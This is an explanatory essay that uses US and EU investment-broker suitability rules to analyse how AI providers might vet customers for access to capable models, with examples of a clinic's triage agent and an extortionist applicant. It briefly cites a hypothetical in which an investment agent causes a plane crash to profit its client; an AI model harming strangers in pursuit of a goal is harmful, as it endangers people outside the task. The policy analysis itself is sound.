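# Suitability assessments for access to capable AI models, based on the duties of investment brokers

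## What a suitability duty requires of a broker

A suitability duty is a legal obligation on people who sell investments. In the United States, a stockbroker who recommends an investment must have a reasonable basis for believing that it suits the customer's age, finances, goals and tolerance for loss. A broker who recommends a speculative stock to someone who cannot afford to lose the money breaks this rule, even after explaining every risk.

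Companies that sell access to the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models have started to make similar judgments. A model that can find flaws in software will help a hospital's security team repair them but will also help an extortionist exploit them. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, therefore asks some customers who they are and what work they do before it relaxes its safeguards. Legislators could turn that practice into a duty modelled on the broker's and enforced by a regulator. How much of the broker's duty would be useful to borrow depends on what it requires, why it arose and how well it has worked.

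### The informed seller and the trusting buyer

In *Charles Hughes & Co. v. Securities and Exchange Com'n* (1943), the Second Circuit, a US federal appeals court, held that a firm with expert knowledge that offers advice has a special duty not to exploit its customers' ignorance of the market. In the early 1940s the New York firm sold securities to customers who were nearly all widows or single women with little knowledge of investing. One of its salesmen telephoned a Mrs Stella Furbeck about a "wonderful" stock. She was not interested, but he called again the next day and kept calling until she bought. He and a colleague won her confidence so completely that she more or less left her portfolio in their hands, and every few days one of them had something new for her to buy. She and the other customers paid between 16.1 and 40.9 per cent above the market price, and nobody at the firm told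 them so. The court upheld an order of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the national regulator, revoking the firm's registration.

The suitability duty covers investments that are fairly priced and accurately described but wrong for the buyer. Unsuitability is harder to measure than overcharging, which anyone can check afterwards against the market price. Mundheim (1965), in *Professional Responsibilities of Broker-Dealers*, started from what he called a homely truth, that nobody can judge an investment without knowing the buyer's goals and needs. A thousand shares of a company may suit one investor, while another should hold no more than a hundred and a third should hold none.

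Mundheim argued that brokers should be responsible for suitability because customers rely on them. Brokers had worked hard to persuade the public that they were professionals, and an advertisement in the Wall Street Journal in October 1964 urged customers to discuss their investments as frankly as they would discuss their health with the family doctor. Having invited that trust, brokers could hardly disclaim responsibility once a customer acted on it. By the same reasoning, the duty weakens as customers rely less on the broker. Mundheim generally saw no reliance when the broker acts as a mere "order clerk" and executes a purchase that the customer has already decided on.

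Some critics replied that brokerage was a sales business and ought to admit it. Others doubted that anyone could do what the duty demanded. Ernest Boruski, a mutual fund salesman, wrote to the SEC in 1962 that it made no sense for one person to judge what suits another when most people don't really know what suits themselves. This objection is stronger than it may look, and regulators never refuted it, but they required less than a correct judgment. A broker needs a reasonable basis for a recommendation, using facts that a diligent person could gather at the time, and does not guarantee that the investment will do well.

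### From a trade association's rule to federal regulation

The duty began as self-regulation by securities dealers. Mundheim traces it to the founding of the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) in 1938. The NASD's Rules of Fair Practice required members to have reasonable grounds for believing that a recommendation was suitable for the customer, based on "the facts, if any, disclosed by such customer" about their finances and other holdings.

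The words "if any" left room to argue that a broker who knew nothing about a customer's finances had no duty to consider them. A seller named Gerald Greenberg made this argument in a 1960 case, one of several about "boiler rooms", operations that pushed obscure, speculative stocks to strangers over the telephone. The SEC rejected the argument and held that sellers had to inquire. In a later case against a large and reputable firm, however, the NASD confined the rule to brokers who had obtained financial information and disregarded it. A 1963 SEC study of the securities markets pointed out that salesmen might therefore take care to learn as little as possible.

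The New York Stock Exchange's Rule 405, which brokers called the "know your customer" rule, required member firms to use due diligence to learn the essential facts about every customer. According to Mundheim, the Exchange appeared to regard the rule mainly as protection for firms against customers who would not pay for what they had ordered, even though it sounds like a suitability duty.

Neither body enforced suitability vigorously. In *Broker-Dealer Obligations to Customers*, Fishman (1966) reported only 35 NASD proceedings for breaches of the suitability rule from the association's founding through 1961, and concluded that the rule had failed as an ethical standard.

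Meanwhile the SEC was building a legal foundation that did not depend on the industry's own code. Under the shingle theory, a broker who "hangs out his shingle" (puts up a business sign) implicitly promises to deal fairly with customers. If the broker then deals unfairly, that promise was false, and the anti-fraud laws apply. The SEC had used this reasoning against Charles Hughes & Co. over prices. It later applied the same reasoning to advice, because someone who recommends a security implies that there are good grounds for recommending it.

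The standard statement of that extension is the Second Circuit's decision in *Hanly v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (1969). Five salesmen had recommended stock in U.S. Sonics, an electronic parts maker that had lost money every year since its founding and was insolvent while they were selling it. One of them, relying partly on an anonymous 14-page report with no financial statements, told customers that the stock would double or triple. The salesmen argued that they had been optimistic in good faith about a speculative company. The court held that a salesman who recommends a stock implies that he has reasonably investigated it, and that he must tell the customer if he lacks essential information. The standard is no lower when the customer is sophisticated. Four of the five lost the right to work in the industry, and the SEC barred the fifth for 60 days.

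The SEC went much further for one product, the equity funding program, in which a customer bought mutual fund shares, pledged them for a loan and spent the loan on life insurance premiums. From the early 1960s, Rule 15c2-5 required the seller to collect the customer's financial details, decide whether the whole package was suitable and give the customer the reasons in writing. The seller could not sell the package without finding it suitable, even to an expert who wanted it anyway. Boruski's letter was the only one to oppose this part of the rule.

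The modern rules date from when the two older rulebooks were merged. By then the NASD had become the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory body that writes and enforces rules for US brokers under the SEC's oversight. As the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule Change To Adopt FINRA Rules* (2010) explains, FINRA took its Rule 2090 (Know Your Customer) largely from the Exchange's Rule 405, and its Rule 2111 (Suitability) from the NASD rule. Both took effect in July 2012. In 2019 the SEC adopted Regulation Best Interest, which has governed most recommendations to individual investors since 30 June 2020.

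### Three components and one retiree

The current text, FINRA's *2111. Suitability*, starts by requiring the broker to use reasonable diligence to learn the customer's investment profile. It lists nine elements of that profile. Four describe the customer's circumstances: age, tax position, finances and needs, and existing investments. The other five concern the investing itself: goals, experience, time horizon, liquidity needs and risk tolerance.

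A broker must also consider anything else the customer discloses in connection with the recommendation, and may leave out an element only with a specific, documented reason for thinking it irrelevant. FINRA explained the less obvious terms in guidance from 2011 and 2012. The time horizon is how long the customer expects to invest to reach a goal. Liquidity needs are the extent to which the customer may have to turn the investment into cash quickly and without a large loss. Risk tolerance is both the ability and the willingness to lose money in exchange for the chance of a higher return, so a customer who is willing to take risks but has no savings does not have a high risk tolerance.

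Rule 2111 divides the duty into reasonable-basis, customer-specific and quantitative suitability. An example of Mundheim's easiest case can show how each applies. Suppose a retired woman who has never invested before holds much of her life savings in an account with a broker she trusts completely. She wants stable capital and a steady income, but the broker recommends a leveraged fund, which uses borrowing or derivatives to deliver twice the daily return of a share index.

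Reasonable-basis suitability requires the broker to understand the product and to have grounds for believing that it suits at least some investors. This fund doubles the index's daily return. If the index falls by 10 per cent on Monday, from 100 to 90, and rises by 11.1 per cent on Tuesday, it returns to 100. The fund falls by 20 per cent on Monday, from 100 to 80, and gains 22.2 per cent on Tuesday, which brings it only to 97.8, so its owner has lost 2.2 per cent. Over months of such swings the gap can grow large, and a broker who thinks that the fund doubles the index's return over a year does not understand it. Recommending a product without that understanding is itself a violation of the rule, whoever the customer is. A broker who does understand the fund can easily pass this part of the test, since a professional trader might sensibly want a doubled position for a single day.

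Customer-specific suitability requires the broker to have a reasonable basis for believing that the recommendation fits this customer's profile, and this one doesn't. The retiree is investing for years and wants income and stability, so a fund designed around daily returns, with amplified swings, is a poor match. She also lacks the experience to recognise the problem. Liquidity is a weaker objection, because she could sell on any trading day, though possibly at a bad price.

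Suitability also depends on how much of the customer's portfolio an investment makes up. Mundheim thought that one or two risky securities in a cautious portfolio were not necessarily improper, and that the portfolio should be judged as a whole. FINRA likewise permits a broker who knows the customer's overall holdings to judge a recommendation against them, if the customer agrees. A leveraged fund that made up 1 per cent of the retiree's savings would be less clearly unsuitable than one that made up half.

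Quantitative suitability requires the broker to have a reasonable basis for believing that a series of recommended trades, taken together, is not excessive for the customer. Suppose the broker recommends that the retiree buy a small position in the fund on Monday, sell it on Wednesday and buy it again the week after. Each trade might be defensible on its own, because the position is small and the fund is designed to be held only briefly. But the total commissions may exceed what she could plausibly earn. FINRA sets no single threshold for excessive trading and looks at signs such as how fast the account turns over.

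Older guidance on this last component is out of date. When FINRA announced Rule 2111 in 2011, quantitative suitability applied only to brokers with actual or de facto control over the account. A broker had de facto control if the customer routinely followed his advice because she could not evaluate it. The trusting retiree's broker would probably have met that condition, but the test would not have covered the broker of a more capable customer who considered and agreed to each proposal, however many trades there were. In 2020 FINRA removed the control condition to match Regulation Best Interest, so quantitative suitability now applies to any series of recommended transactions.

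A broker who advises an institution, such as a pension fund, satisfies the customer-specific part of the rule if the broker has good reason to think the institution can evaluate the risks independently and the institution affirms that it is exercising its own judgment. The reasonable-basis and quantitative parts still apply, so the broker has to understand what they are recommending even when the institution is expert.

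### What Regulation Best Interest took over

Today, the SEC's Regulation Best Interest would govern this recommendation instead of Rule 2111. The regulation covers recommendations to a retail customer, meaning a natural person, or that person's legal representative, who uses the advice primarily for personal, family or household purposes. The retiree fits that definition. To avoid double coverage, FINRA amended Rule 2111 so that it does not apply where the regulation does. Rule 2111 still covers recommendations to pension funds and other institutions, and to customers such as small business owners and charitable trusts.

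The text in eCFR's *Regulation best interest*, from the government's online code of regulations, requires brokers to act in the retail customer's best interest at the time of the recommendation, without putting their own interest first. Brokers meet that standard by meeting four obligations:

- **Disclosure.** The broker gives the customer, in writing, the material facts about the relationship, including fees, limits on the service and conflicts of interest.
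- **Care.** The broker exercises reasonable diligence, care and skill in making the recommendation.
- **Conflict of interest.** The firm maintains and enforces written policies to disclose or eliminate conflicts, and to mitigate those that tempt its individual staff. It must eliminate outright any sales contests, quotas and bonuses that reward selling specific securities within a limited period.
- **Compliance.** The firm maintains and enforces written policies designed to achieve compliance with the whole regulation.

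The care obligation has the same three parts as Rule 2111, in the same order, but with "best interest" in place of "suitable" and with costs expressly added to risks and rewards. FINRA reasoned that any broker who meets the best-interest standard also meets the suitability standard. In practice, the additions mostly concern the broker's own incentives and the comparison of products. According to the SEC's *Regulation Best Interest* (2019), a guide for small firms, a broker should consider the firm's reasonably available alternatives. If the same firm sells a plain bond fund that would give the retiree her income, the broker has to explain, at least to an examiner, why the leveraged fund was better for her.

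The regulation keeps two earlier limits. The SEC judges compliance as of the time of the recommendation, without hindsight. The broker also has no duty to monitor the account afterwards, but one who agrees to do so must treat each review as a new recommendation, even if the broker then says nothing to the customer.

### How suitability differs from its neighbours

Several other duties apply to the same sale, and people often confuse them with suitability. The retiree's broker might have perfect paperwork, with a copy of her passport and a record of the pension lump sum that the money came from. The broker might also have given her a plain warning about how leveraged funds lose value over time, which she read and signed.

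The recommendation violates the suitability duty even though the client had the facts and made her own choice. A law that required only disclosure would allow it. The SEC made this distinction in a 1964 case against Powell & McGowan, a firm in a precarious financial state that had persuaded a senile man of 79, living alone, to invest in the firm itself. The disclosure had been inadequate, but the SEC said the firm should not have made the recommendation "whether or not there was full disclosure".

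Mundheim's version of the duty was more lenient than FINRA's rule. He would have let a broker sell even an investment the broker thought too risky, provided the broker first explained the risks in terms the customer could actually use, because this left the decision to the customer. Under FINRA's rule, a broker cannot disclaim the duty, and a customer's agreement does not make a recommendation suitable.

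The sale would also pass know-your-customer (KYC) checks. Rule 2090 requires a firm to know the essential facts about every customer, meaning those it needs to service the account, follow any special instructions, understand who has authority to act and comply with the law. This duty begins when the account opens, whether or not the firm recommends anything. If the retiree had heard about the fund from a neighbour and called to order it, KYC would still have applied, but Rule 2111 would not, because the broker had not recommended the fund. The suitability duty therefore generally restricts what a broker may recommend but not what a customer may buy. There are exceptions for options, penny stocks and day trading, where US firms must approve certain customers' accounts before those customers can trade, and in Europe, where firms apply an appropriateness test to some sales without advice.

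Unlike the suitability duty, which protects the customer from a bad match, anti-money-laundering rules are meant to protect other people. They require the firm to verify the customer's identity, assess the risk that the customer presents and work out whether any transactions look suspicious enough to report. Suppose a man with a forged passport and stolen money asks for advice on a government bond fund. Even if the fund perfectly fits the profile he gives, the firm should turn him away. Much of the worry about who gets access to powerful AI models is also about harm to others, which a duty copied word for word from the broker's rule would not address.

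Of the duties related to suitability, fiduciary duty is the most similar and the strictest. Investment advisers, whose clients pay them for advice, owe it under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940. An adviser who put the retiree into the leveraged fund would be in breach, just as the broker is. But suppose she had bought a riskier fund at 50, when she was earning well and it suited her, and nobody had looked at it since. Without an agreement to monitor the account, her broker has done nothing wrong, but an adviser with an ongoing mandate should have noticed that she had retired.

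The duty also covers conflicts of interest that are unrelated to whether an investment suits the client. Quimbee's *Hughes v. SEC* summarises a 1949 case about Arleen Hughes (no relation to the Hughes above), who was both adviser and dealer. She bought securities for her own firm's account and sold them to her clients without telling them what she had paid. The SEC acted against her, and a federal appeals court upheld its decision. She would have been in breach even if the securities had suited every client.

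### Models, classifiers and tiers

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The model provider is the company that offers it to customers, usually its developer. Many frontier models have dual-use capabilities, which can be used to protect or to harm. The standard example is finding software flaws. Providers guard these capabilities partly with safety classifiers, which are automated filters that block requests or outputs that look dangerous.

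A filter of this kind checks text, which may not reveal who is asking or with whose permission. A tester hired to break into a client's network may type much the same thing as a thief. For this reason, Anthropic now vets organisations whose defensive work could resemble an attack, as Lagonsin (2026) reports in *ArmorCode gets verified Claude access for cyber defence*.

A provider that vets its customers can offer access tiers, which set the models each customer may use and the safeguards the provider relaxes for them. An early version was a list of chosen companies. In April 2026 Anthropic let Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and others use its unreleased model Claude Mythos to prepare their cyber defences, according to *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access* (Nolan, 2026).

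Anthropic has since built an application process, the *Cyber Verification Program*, which it reorganised in October 2026. Security professionals apply for one of three tiers, and approval loosens the cyber safeguards on the company's Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models. Defense Access covers work such as malware analysis and incident response and is open to individuals. Red Team Access is for organisations only and also covers authorised break-in tests and writing attack code. Specialized Access is for teams that test critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, and Anthropic reviews every application with the US government.

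## Deciding when the duty applies and who owes it

Anthropic set up these tiers by choice. The argument for making every model provider judge its customers, as brokers must, rests on four premises:

1. The seller knows the product better than the buyer does.
2. The product's risk varies from one buyer to another.
3. The seller can learn the buyer's situation at a reasonable cost.
4. The seller gains from selling people more than they should buy.

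The argument for the duty depends on all of these conditions. If sellers knew no more than buyers, the sellers' judgment would add nothing. If the risk were the same for everyone, regulators could simply approve the product or ban it. If inquiries cost too much, the duty would price out people who could have used the product safely. If sellers had nothing to gain from unsuitable sales, they would avoid them without a rule.

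### Testing the premises on AI models

*Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) explains why the law holds experts to special duties. It would be wasteful for everyone to train as a doctor or a financial adviser, so people rely on specialists, which leaves them open to harm. Model providers are specialists in this sense. They test a model before release and hear about its failures from many customers, while a new customer may have tried it for only a few days.

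But a provider often knows less about the customer's field than the customer does. An engineer at an AI company may know that a model sometimes invents references, but not that a nurse on a night shift has no time to check them. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a study of the EU's AI Act, makes this point about developers of general-purpose models that the Act treats as posing systemic risk. These developers have safety obligations for as long as the model is in use, but they typically cannot see the harms that arise in particular settings.

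The retiree knows her own life better than her broker does, but brokers have less trouble here because the relevant facts fit on a form with nine entries and the broker is the expert on what to do with them. The facts that determine whether an AI system is safe in a hospital are harder to list, and the provider may not know which ones to ask for.

This weakens the premise but doesn't refute it, because expertise in medicine is not expertise in AI models. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 11-02* (2011) draws a similar distinction for institutional investors. If a pension fund can judge investments in general but doesn't understand a particular type of instrument, the broker owes it the full duty. Similarly, an AI provider could be responsible for what the model does, and the customer for what the work requires.

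The risk of a model varies between customers, probably more than the risk of most investments does. A marketing firm can throw away a bad slogan, but a hospital may act on a wrong dose. The risk also depends on the use at least as much as on the customer. One hospital can use the same model to write its staff newsletter and to check prescriptions. A broker can use one customer profile for many recommendations, since the customer's age and savings stay much the same whichever fund the broker proposes. A model provider would have to make a new assessment for each serious use.

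Cost is a bigger obstacle. Brokers can learn about their customers cheaply because most customers have no reason to mislead them. According to FINRA, a broker is ordinarily diligent enough if it asks the customer, and it can generally rely on the answers unless something suggests they are wrong. Even so, respondents told the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, that such assessments protect investors but can be burdensome, particularly for simpler products and digital sales, according to The Brussels Times' *EU watchdog targets retail investor barriers, from complex rules to hidden fees* (2026). People commonly buy access to AI models online for small sums, and an interview could easily cost more than the customer will ever pay. A full assessment therefore makes sense only for uses or capabilities that could do serious harm. Some applicants will lie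 to get that access, so asking them is not enough.

Brokerage offers plain evidence that sellers gain from overselling. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 12-25* (2012) lists brokers who violated the suitability rule by putting their own interests first. One encouraged customers to borrow to buy more securities so that he would earn more commission. Another wanted to keep his job, so he recommended new share issues that his firm was pushing. A third had his customers buy promissory notes to fund his own business.

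Model providers have a milder version of this incentive. They often charge by the amount of text a model processes, and charge more for stronger models, so they earn more when a customer buys a stronger model than the work needs or automates work that a person should do. The incentive is weaker still with dangerous customers. A large provider gains little from a criminal's subscription compared with what it would lose in the scandal if he used the model to shut down a hospital. It might still let him in, but more likely because it rushed or skimped on its checks than because it wanted his fees.

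### The unlucky clinic and the impostor

All four premises describe a buyer whom the purchase might harm. A suitability duty protects that buyer, whereas most vetting by AI companies protects other people from the buyer.

Suppose a small clinic asks a provider's sales team for help with its inbox. The team recommends an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision, to sort patients' messages by urgency. The agent works well in English, but a third of the clinic's patients write in Portuguese, and it sometimes classifies their messages about chest pain as routine.

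The broker's duty fits this case with little change. Under reasonable-basis suitability, the provider would have to know how often the agent misjudges messages, and in which languages, before recommending it to any clinic. The agent may well suit a clinic whose patients all write in English. Under customer-specific suitability, the provider would have to ask who this clinic's patients are, and could not recommend the agent unless a nurse read the Portuguese messages. Quantitative suitability also applies, though in a very different form. If the provider later proposes that the agent also book appointments and renew prescriptions, the nurse may be able to check any one of these tasks but not all of them at once.

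The clinic's bad purchase harms its patients most, and they never agreed to it, whereas the retiree in the brokerage case loses her own money. FINRA's principle that a customer's agreement does not make a recommendation suitable is therefore easier to justify for the clinic than for the retiree.

Suppose an extortionist posing as an employee of a security firm applies for a model with relaxed cyber safeguards. By the broker's standard, the model suits him well. He understands it, can afford it and accepts the risks, and greater skill at breaking into networks only makes it more useful for his goals. A provider that applied customer-specific suitability literally would approve him even if he admitted he was an extortionist.

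Some of the doctrine still applies. The provider must understand what the model can do and have grounds for believing that at least some customers should have it. It must make diligent inquiries, follow up warning signs and decide on the evidence available at the time. It cannot discharge the duty by having the applicant tick a box promising good behaviour. The idea behind quantitative suitability is also useful, since the extortionist might request an attack in pieces that each look innocent.

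However, the assessment has to judge whether the customer is likely to use the model against others, rather than whether the model serves the customer's interests. The exemption for institutions would have to be reversed, so that expertise brings more scrutiny. A broker owes less to a customer who can evaluate the risks independently, but an applicant who is expert at breaking into networks is more dangerous if he is lying about why he wants the model.

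Brokers guard against harm by customers through know-your-customer (KYC) checks rather than suitability assessments. *Notice to Members 01-23* (2001), issued by FINRA's predecessor, the NASD, explains that these checks protect the integrity of the markets as well as the firm. An AI duty that covered both the clinic and the extortionist would have to combine this purpose with the reasoned judgment about fit that suitability assessments require.

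### Proposals to borrow fiduciary duty

Legal scholars have considered applying a different duty, fiduciary duty, to AI. Benthall and Shekman describe how a company that already owes fiduciary duties could build AI systems that comply with them. Its designers would establish whose interests the system serves and what those interests are, then make the system pursue them loyally and carefully. One argument for such duties is that contracts are always incomplete. People rarely read the terms they accept online, and could not foresee every situation if they did, so a general duty of loyalty covers what the contract leaves out. Benthall and Shekman take no position on which systems the law should hold to this standard. *Law Informs Code* (2022) does take one, arguing for stronger fiduciary obligations as AI becomes more advanced.

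Nay (2023), in *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries*, would use the fiduciary standard to instruct the AI itself, because nobody can write down in advance what an agent should do in every situation. In his example, a woman has an AI agent manage her investments to maximise her wealth for retirement. The agent takes enormous risks, which raise her expected wealth but may leave her without enough to live on. Its designers correct the objective, but the next version makes a client rich in assets that she cannot sell without causing their price to collapse. A broker would recognise the first failure as a matter of risk tolerance and the second as one of liquidity. In Nay's last case, the harm falls on strangers while the client gets richer. The agent bets against certain shares and then causes a plane crash that makes them fall.

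Nay expects legal standards to reduce such side effects as well. But these proposals mainly concern how an AI system should treat the person it serves. A loyal agent would help the clinic if it admitted that it was unreliable in Portuguese. The proposals would not require the provider to decide beforehand whether the clinic should have the agent, and an agent more loyal to the extortionist would make matters worse.

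### What counts as a recommendation

The American suitability duty depends on the word "recommendation", which FINRA has declined to define. FINRA considers the content, context and presentation of a broker's communication, and whether a reasonable person would see it as a suggestion to act. The 2001 notice, which FINRA issued as online trading was spreading, calls such a suggestion a "call to action". The test is objective, so the broker's intent does not matter. The more closely a message is tailored to a particular customer, the more likely it is to count as a recommendation.

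The notice gives examples of what does and does not trigger the duty. If the retiree requests a research report and her broker sends it, that may well not be a recommendation, but it is more likely to be one if the broker adds a note urging her to act on the report. A tool triggers the duty if it takes her age and risk tolerance and then lists particular securities to buy, but not if it only suggests putting 60 per cent of her money in shares, 20 per cent in bonds and 20 per cent in cash. Software that analyses her behaviour on the firm's website and sends her specific suggestions also triggers it, even if she does not know about the analysis. Searching the whole market by her own criteria does not, provided the firm has not rigged the results to favour securities it deals in.

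Two further principles matter for software. FINRA treats a communication the same whether a person or a computer program starts it, and it accepts that several acts may together amount to a recommendation when none would alone. FINRA and the SEC also take the view that a broker who trades in a customer's account without telling her has implicitly recommended the trade, so a recommendation can exist without a message.

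Brokers owe no suitability duty on self-directed trades because the customer has not relied on the broker, who is only what Mundheim calls an order clerk. A firm may still assess these trades for its own business reasons. Another argument for the exemption is that a duty covering every order would limit liberty by letting brokers decide what adults may do with their own money. Both arguments are weak when the buyer may harm somebody else. An extortionist seeking access to an AI model needs no advice and has no right to do what he is planning. Yet a duty triggered by a recommendation, as FINRA's is, would never cover him, because he would place an order without one.

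### Europe's test for sales without advice

European law does cover the order clerk. MiFID II, the main EU law on investment services, has a suitability rule for advice and portfolio management in Article 25(2), much like the American one. Article 25(3) adds a lighter appropriateness test for other investment services. The firm must ask about the customer's knowledge and experience of the type of product, but need not ask about finances or goals. It must then decide whether the product is appropriate. ESMA's *MiFID II supervisory briefing on appropriateness* (2019) explains that this means establishing whether the customer can understand the risks.

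If the product is not appropriate, the firm must warn the customer. If the customer will not say enough about her experience, the firm must warn her that it cannot tell whether the product is appropriate. Both warnings can use standard wording, and the sale can go ahead after either one.

If the retiree had ordered the leveraged fund herself through a European firm, the firm would therefore have had to find out that she had never invested before and warn her. The test would not protect a former derivatives trader who understood the fund but could not afford to lose the money.

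Article 25(4) exempts simple products, such as listed shares, ordinary bonds and most standard investment funds, from the appropriateness test. The firm can skip the test if the customer initiated the service, the firm has clearly told her that it will not assess appropriateness, and it complies with the rules on conflicts of interest. The exemption generally does not apply if the firm also lends her money. A product counts as simple if its risk is easy to understand, even if that risk is high. Shares in a listed company close to bankruptcy can therefore qualify, but a low-risk bond with a derivative inside it does not.

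Under an EU reform package called the Retail Investment Strategy, a firm that finds a product inappropriate, or cannot decide, will no longer be able to proceed after just a warning. The customer will have to expressly request it, according to the law firm Linklaters' *EU Retail Investment Strategy* (2026). The package will also lighten the suitability test for advice on diversified, low-cost and simple products, where advisers will no longer have to assess the client's experience or existing portfolio in full. The European Commission's *Call for advice on RIS to ESMA* (2026) puts the final votes in the last quarter of 2026 and publication in January 2027 at the latest. Most of the changes will apply 30 months after publication, around the middle of 2029.

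The European test's trigger is useful for AI because it does not depend on whether advice is given. The test's warning is much less useful. It might make the clinic reconsider, but the extortionist has enough knowledge and experience to pass the test, and if he failed, he would ignore the warning. The provider therefore has to be able to refuse access when the danger is to other people.

### Four ways of getting access to a model

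The first case is a customer who opens an account on a provider's website and chooses a model from a price list. In FINRA's terms, this is an order. The price list resembles marketing material, which ordinarily is not a recommendation by itself. A European-style rule would require some check unless the product was simple. An everyday chatbot with all its safeguards in place could qualify as simple, unlike an agent that makes payments from the customer's bank account. For dual-use capabilities, lawmakers would have to define the exemption by potential harm rather than difficulty of understanding, because a model that writes working attack code may be very easy to use, which makes it more dangerous.

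A sales team's proposal is a recommendation under either system if it names a model and a task for the clinic to give it, even if the contract says the clinic makes its own decision. The clinic would not need to have an account already, because FINRA applies the rule to recommendations made to potential investors who then buy through the firm. A general brochure on AI in healthcare would probably not count as a recommendation unless it urged clinics to buy a particular product.

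Automatic routing, in which software chooses the model that answers each request, often without telling the user, is a harder case. The provider has not suggested anything to the user, so there is no call to action. But regulators treat the closest equivalent in brokerage, a trade that a broker makes without telling the customer, as a recommendation. On this view, a provider that routes the clinic's urgent messages to a cheaper and weaker model has made a choice on the clinic's behalf and should be held responsible for it. Requiring a suitability analysis for each of a million requests a day would be unreasonable, but the duty could apply to the design of the router instead. The provider would then need grounds for believing that its rules for choosing a model are safe for the customers and tasks they cover.

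A provider may also review an application and place the applicant in an access tier. Of everything on the list, this looks most like a suitability judgment, since the provider studies an individual's circumstances and decides what that individual may have, but it would probably not trigger FINRA's rule. According to the FINRA notice of 2001, a firm that gathers information about a customer but recommends nothing owes no suitability duty, even if it has gathered everything a suitability analysis needs. Reserving some kinds of research for "premium" customers does not by itself trigger the duty either. The closer precedent is the approval that US firms must give before certain customers can trade options.

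For dangerous capabilities, the decision to grant access would therefore need to trigger an AI duty, no matter who proposed the access. FINRA's trigger could also apply in cases like the clinic's, where the customer relies on the provider's suggestion.

### Who owes the duty when four parties are involved

So far the clinic has dealt directly with the model's developer, but often it would not. Suppose it buys its agent from a health software company, which built the agent on a frontier model rented through a cloud platform, a company that sells computing power and access to other firms' models. The developer knows most about the model's abilities and built-in safeguards. The platform knows who pays the bill. The software company chose the task and can test the agent on it, but only the clinic knows its own patients and staff.

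The AI Act already gives these parties different obligations. Its definition of a provider, which *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (2025) quotes, covers anyone who develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under their own name. Under this definition, the developer would be the provider of the model and the software company would be the provider of the agent. The clinic would be a "deployer", the Act's term for an organisation that uses a system. *Regulating AI Agents* explains that developers of general-purpose models must give the companies that build on them the information they need to meet their own obligations. It also explains that a deployer assessing the risks to people's data has to rely on what the provider of a high-risk system has told it.

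Brokerage rules suggest that the firm dealing directly with the end customer should judge fit. FINRA does not count other brokers and dealers as customers, so a firm that recommends a security to another broker owes it no suitability duty, but a broker who then recommends the security to an investor owes that investor one. *Law Informs Code* describes a similar gradation among fiduciaries. A trustee has heavy obligations, while a company that compiles a share index has only a tenuous obligation to investors in a fund that tracks it, if an adviser acts as intermediary.

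By this reasoning, the software company should judge whether the agent suits the clinic, because it proposed the agent and the clinic relied on that proposal. The developer would owe the reasonable-basis part of the duty, which means understanding the model and telling the software company where it fails. A cloud platform that only supplies the connection would owe the clinic little. But if its staff recommended the agent and it earned money from the sale, it should share the duty, even if the clinic's contract was with another company. Similarly, FINRA applies its rule to a broker who receives compensation for a sale, directly or indirectly, even when the investor's holding is held with the fund company.

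The comparison with a share index fails for dangerous capabilities because a buyer cannot use an index to break into a bank. If the law left the whole judgment to the last seller in the chain, the extortionist would look for the most careless seller or become a reseller himself. The developer should therefore have to decide which companies may pass on a model with relaxed safeguards, and those companies should have to assess their own customers first. The platform could confirm who holds each account and report warning signs to the developer. End users cannot owe a suitability duty to themselves, but the law could require them to tell the truth and keep to the use they described.

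Under such an arrangement, each company may assume that another has done the checking. If they all check, an honest clinic will answer the same questions three times. One named party could make each assessment, and the others could rely on it unless they had reason to doubt it, much as a broker may rely on a customer's answers. That would save effort but make the whole chain depend on how carefully one company checks.

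Brokerage now faces a version of this problem. Democratic members of the House Financial Services Committee have urged the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, to explain how the agency views brokerage and investment advice through AI agents, according to Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents*. Their concerns include brokers' responsibilities and AI developers' accountability. The brokers' position is fairly clear, since a firm is responsible for a recommendation whether a person or a program makes it. But the suitability rule binds only brokers, and a developer does not become a broker merely because a broker uses its model to produce advice.

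## Establishing what the model can do

Whichever company makes the assessment must first establish what the model can do. A provider that doesn't know how well its model writes attack code cannot sensibly decide who should have access to it, however much it learns about the applicants. Brokers call this work product diligence, and reasonable-basis suitability requires it.

### Product diligence

The amount of work depends on the product. FINRA generally expects no written justification for recommending shares in a large, established company. For more complex or risky products, it expects more evidence, and its examiners are more concerned when a broker has none. Documenting an unsuitable recommendation doesn't make it suitable.

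Brokers must do this work even when a product is already on the market. When a company registers securities for public sale, the SEC reviews whether the company has disclosed the material facts. It does not judge whether anyone should buy the securities. If every broker took a product's availability as proof of its quality, nobody would check the quality.

An AI provider might similarly argue that withholding a capability is pointless if a rival already sells it. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, examined the safety policies of twelve AI companies and found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors. They warned that this could weaken standards across the industry. The argument has some merit when criminals can already get the capability for free, since one more seller adds little harm. But it doesn't show that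 the provider understands its own model, and it is circular if each company cites the others.

### Leveraged funds in a volatile market

In 2012 FINRA sanctioned Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, UBS and Wells Fargo for selling exchange-traded funds that they had not properly investigated. The funds were leveraged, like the one the retiree's broker recommended, or inverse, meaning they rise when an index falls. The firms sold $27 billion of them in 18 months, according to InvestmentNews' *Four firms to pay $9M for selling too-risky ETFs* (2012).

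The firms had not done enough work on the effects of the daily reset. In the earlier example, the doubled fund went from 100 to 97.8 over two days. An inverse fund would have risen to 110 on the first day, when the index fell 10 per cent, and then lost 11.1 per cent on the second, also ending at 97.8. An investor could therefore have lost the same amount betting in either direction, although the index ended where it began. The firms sold these funds from January 2008 to June 2009, during the volatile markets of the financial crisis.

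FINRA's investigators found that some customers had held the funds for extended periods in those markets. Some of these customers had conservative goals, so the recommendations also failed the customer-specific test. More broadly, FINRA found that the firms had no reasonable basis for recommending the funds to their retail customers, because the firms had not adequately researched the funds' risks and features. FINRA's head of enforcement, Brad Bennett, said that firms must understand such products and train their sales staff before offering them.

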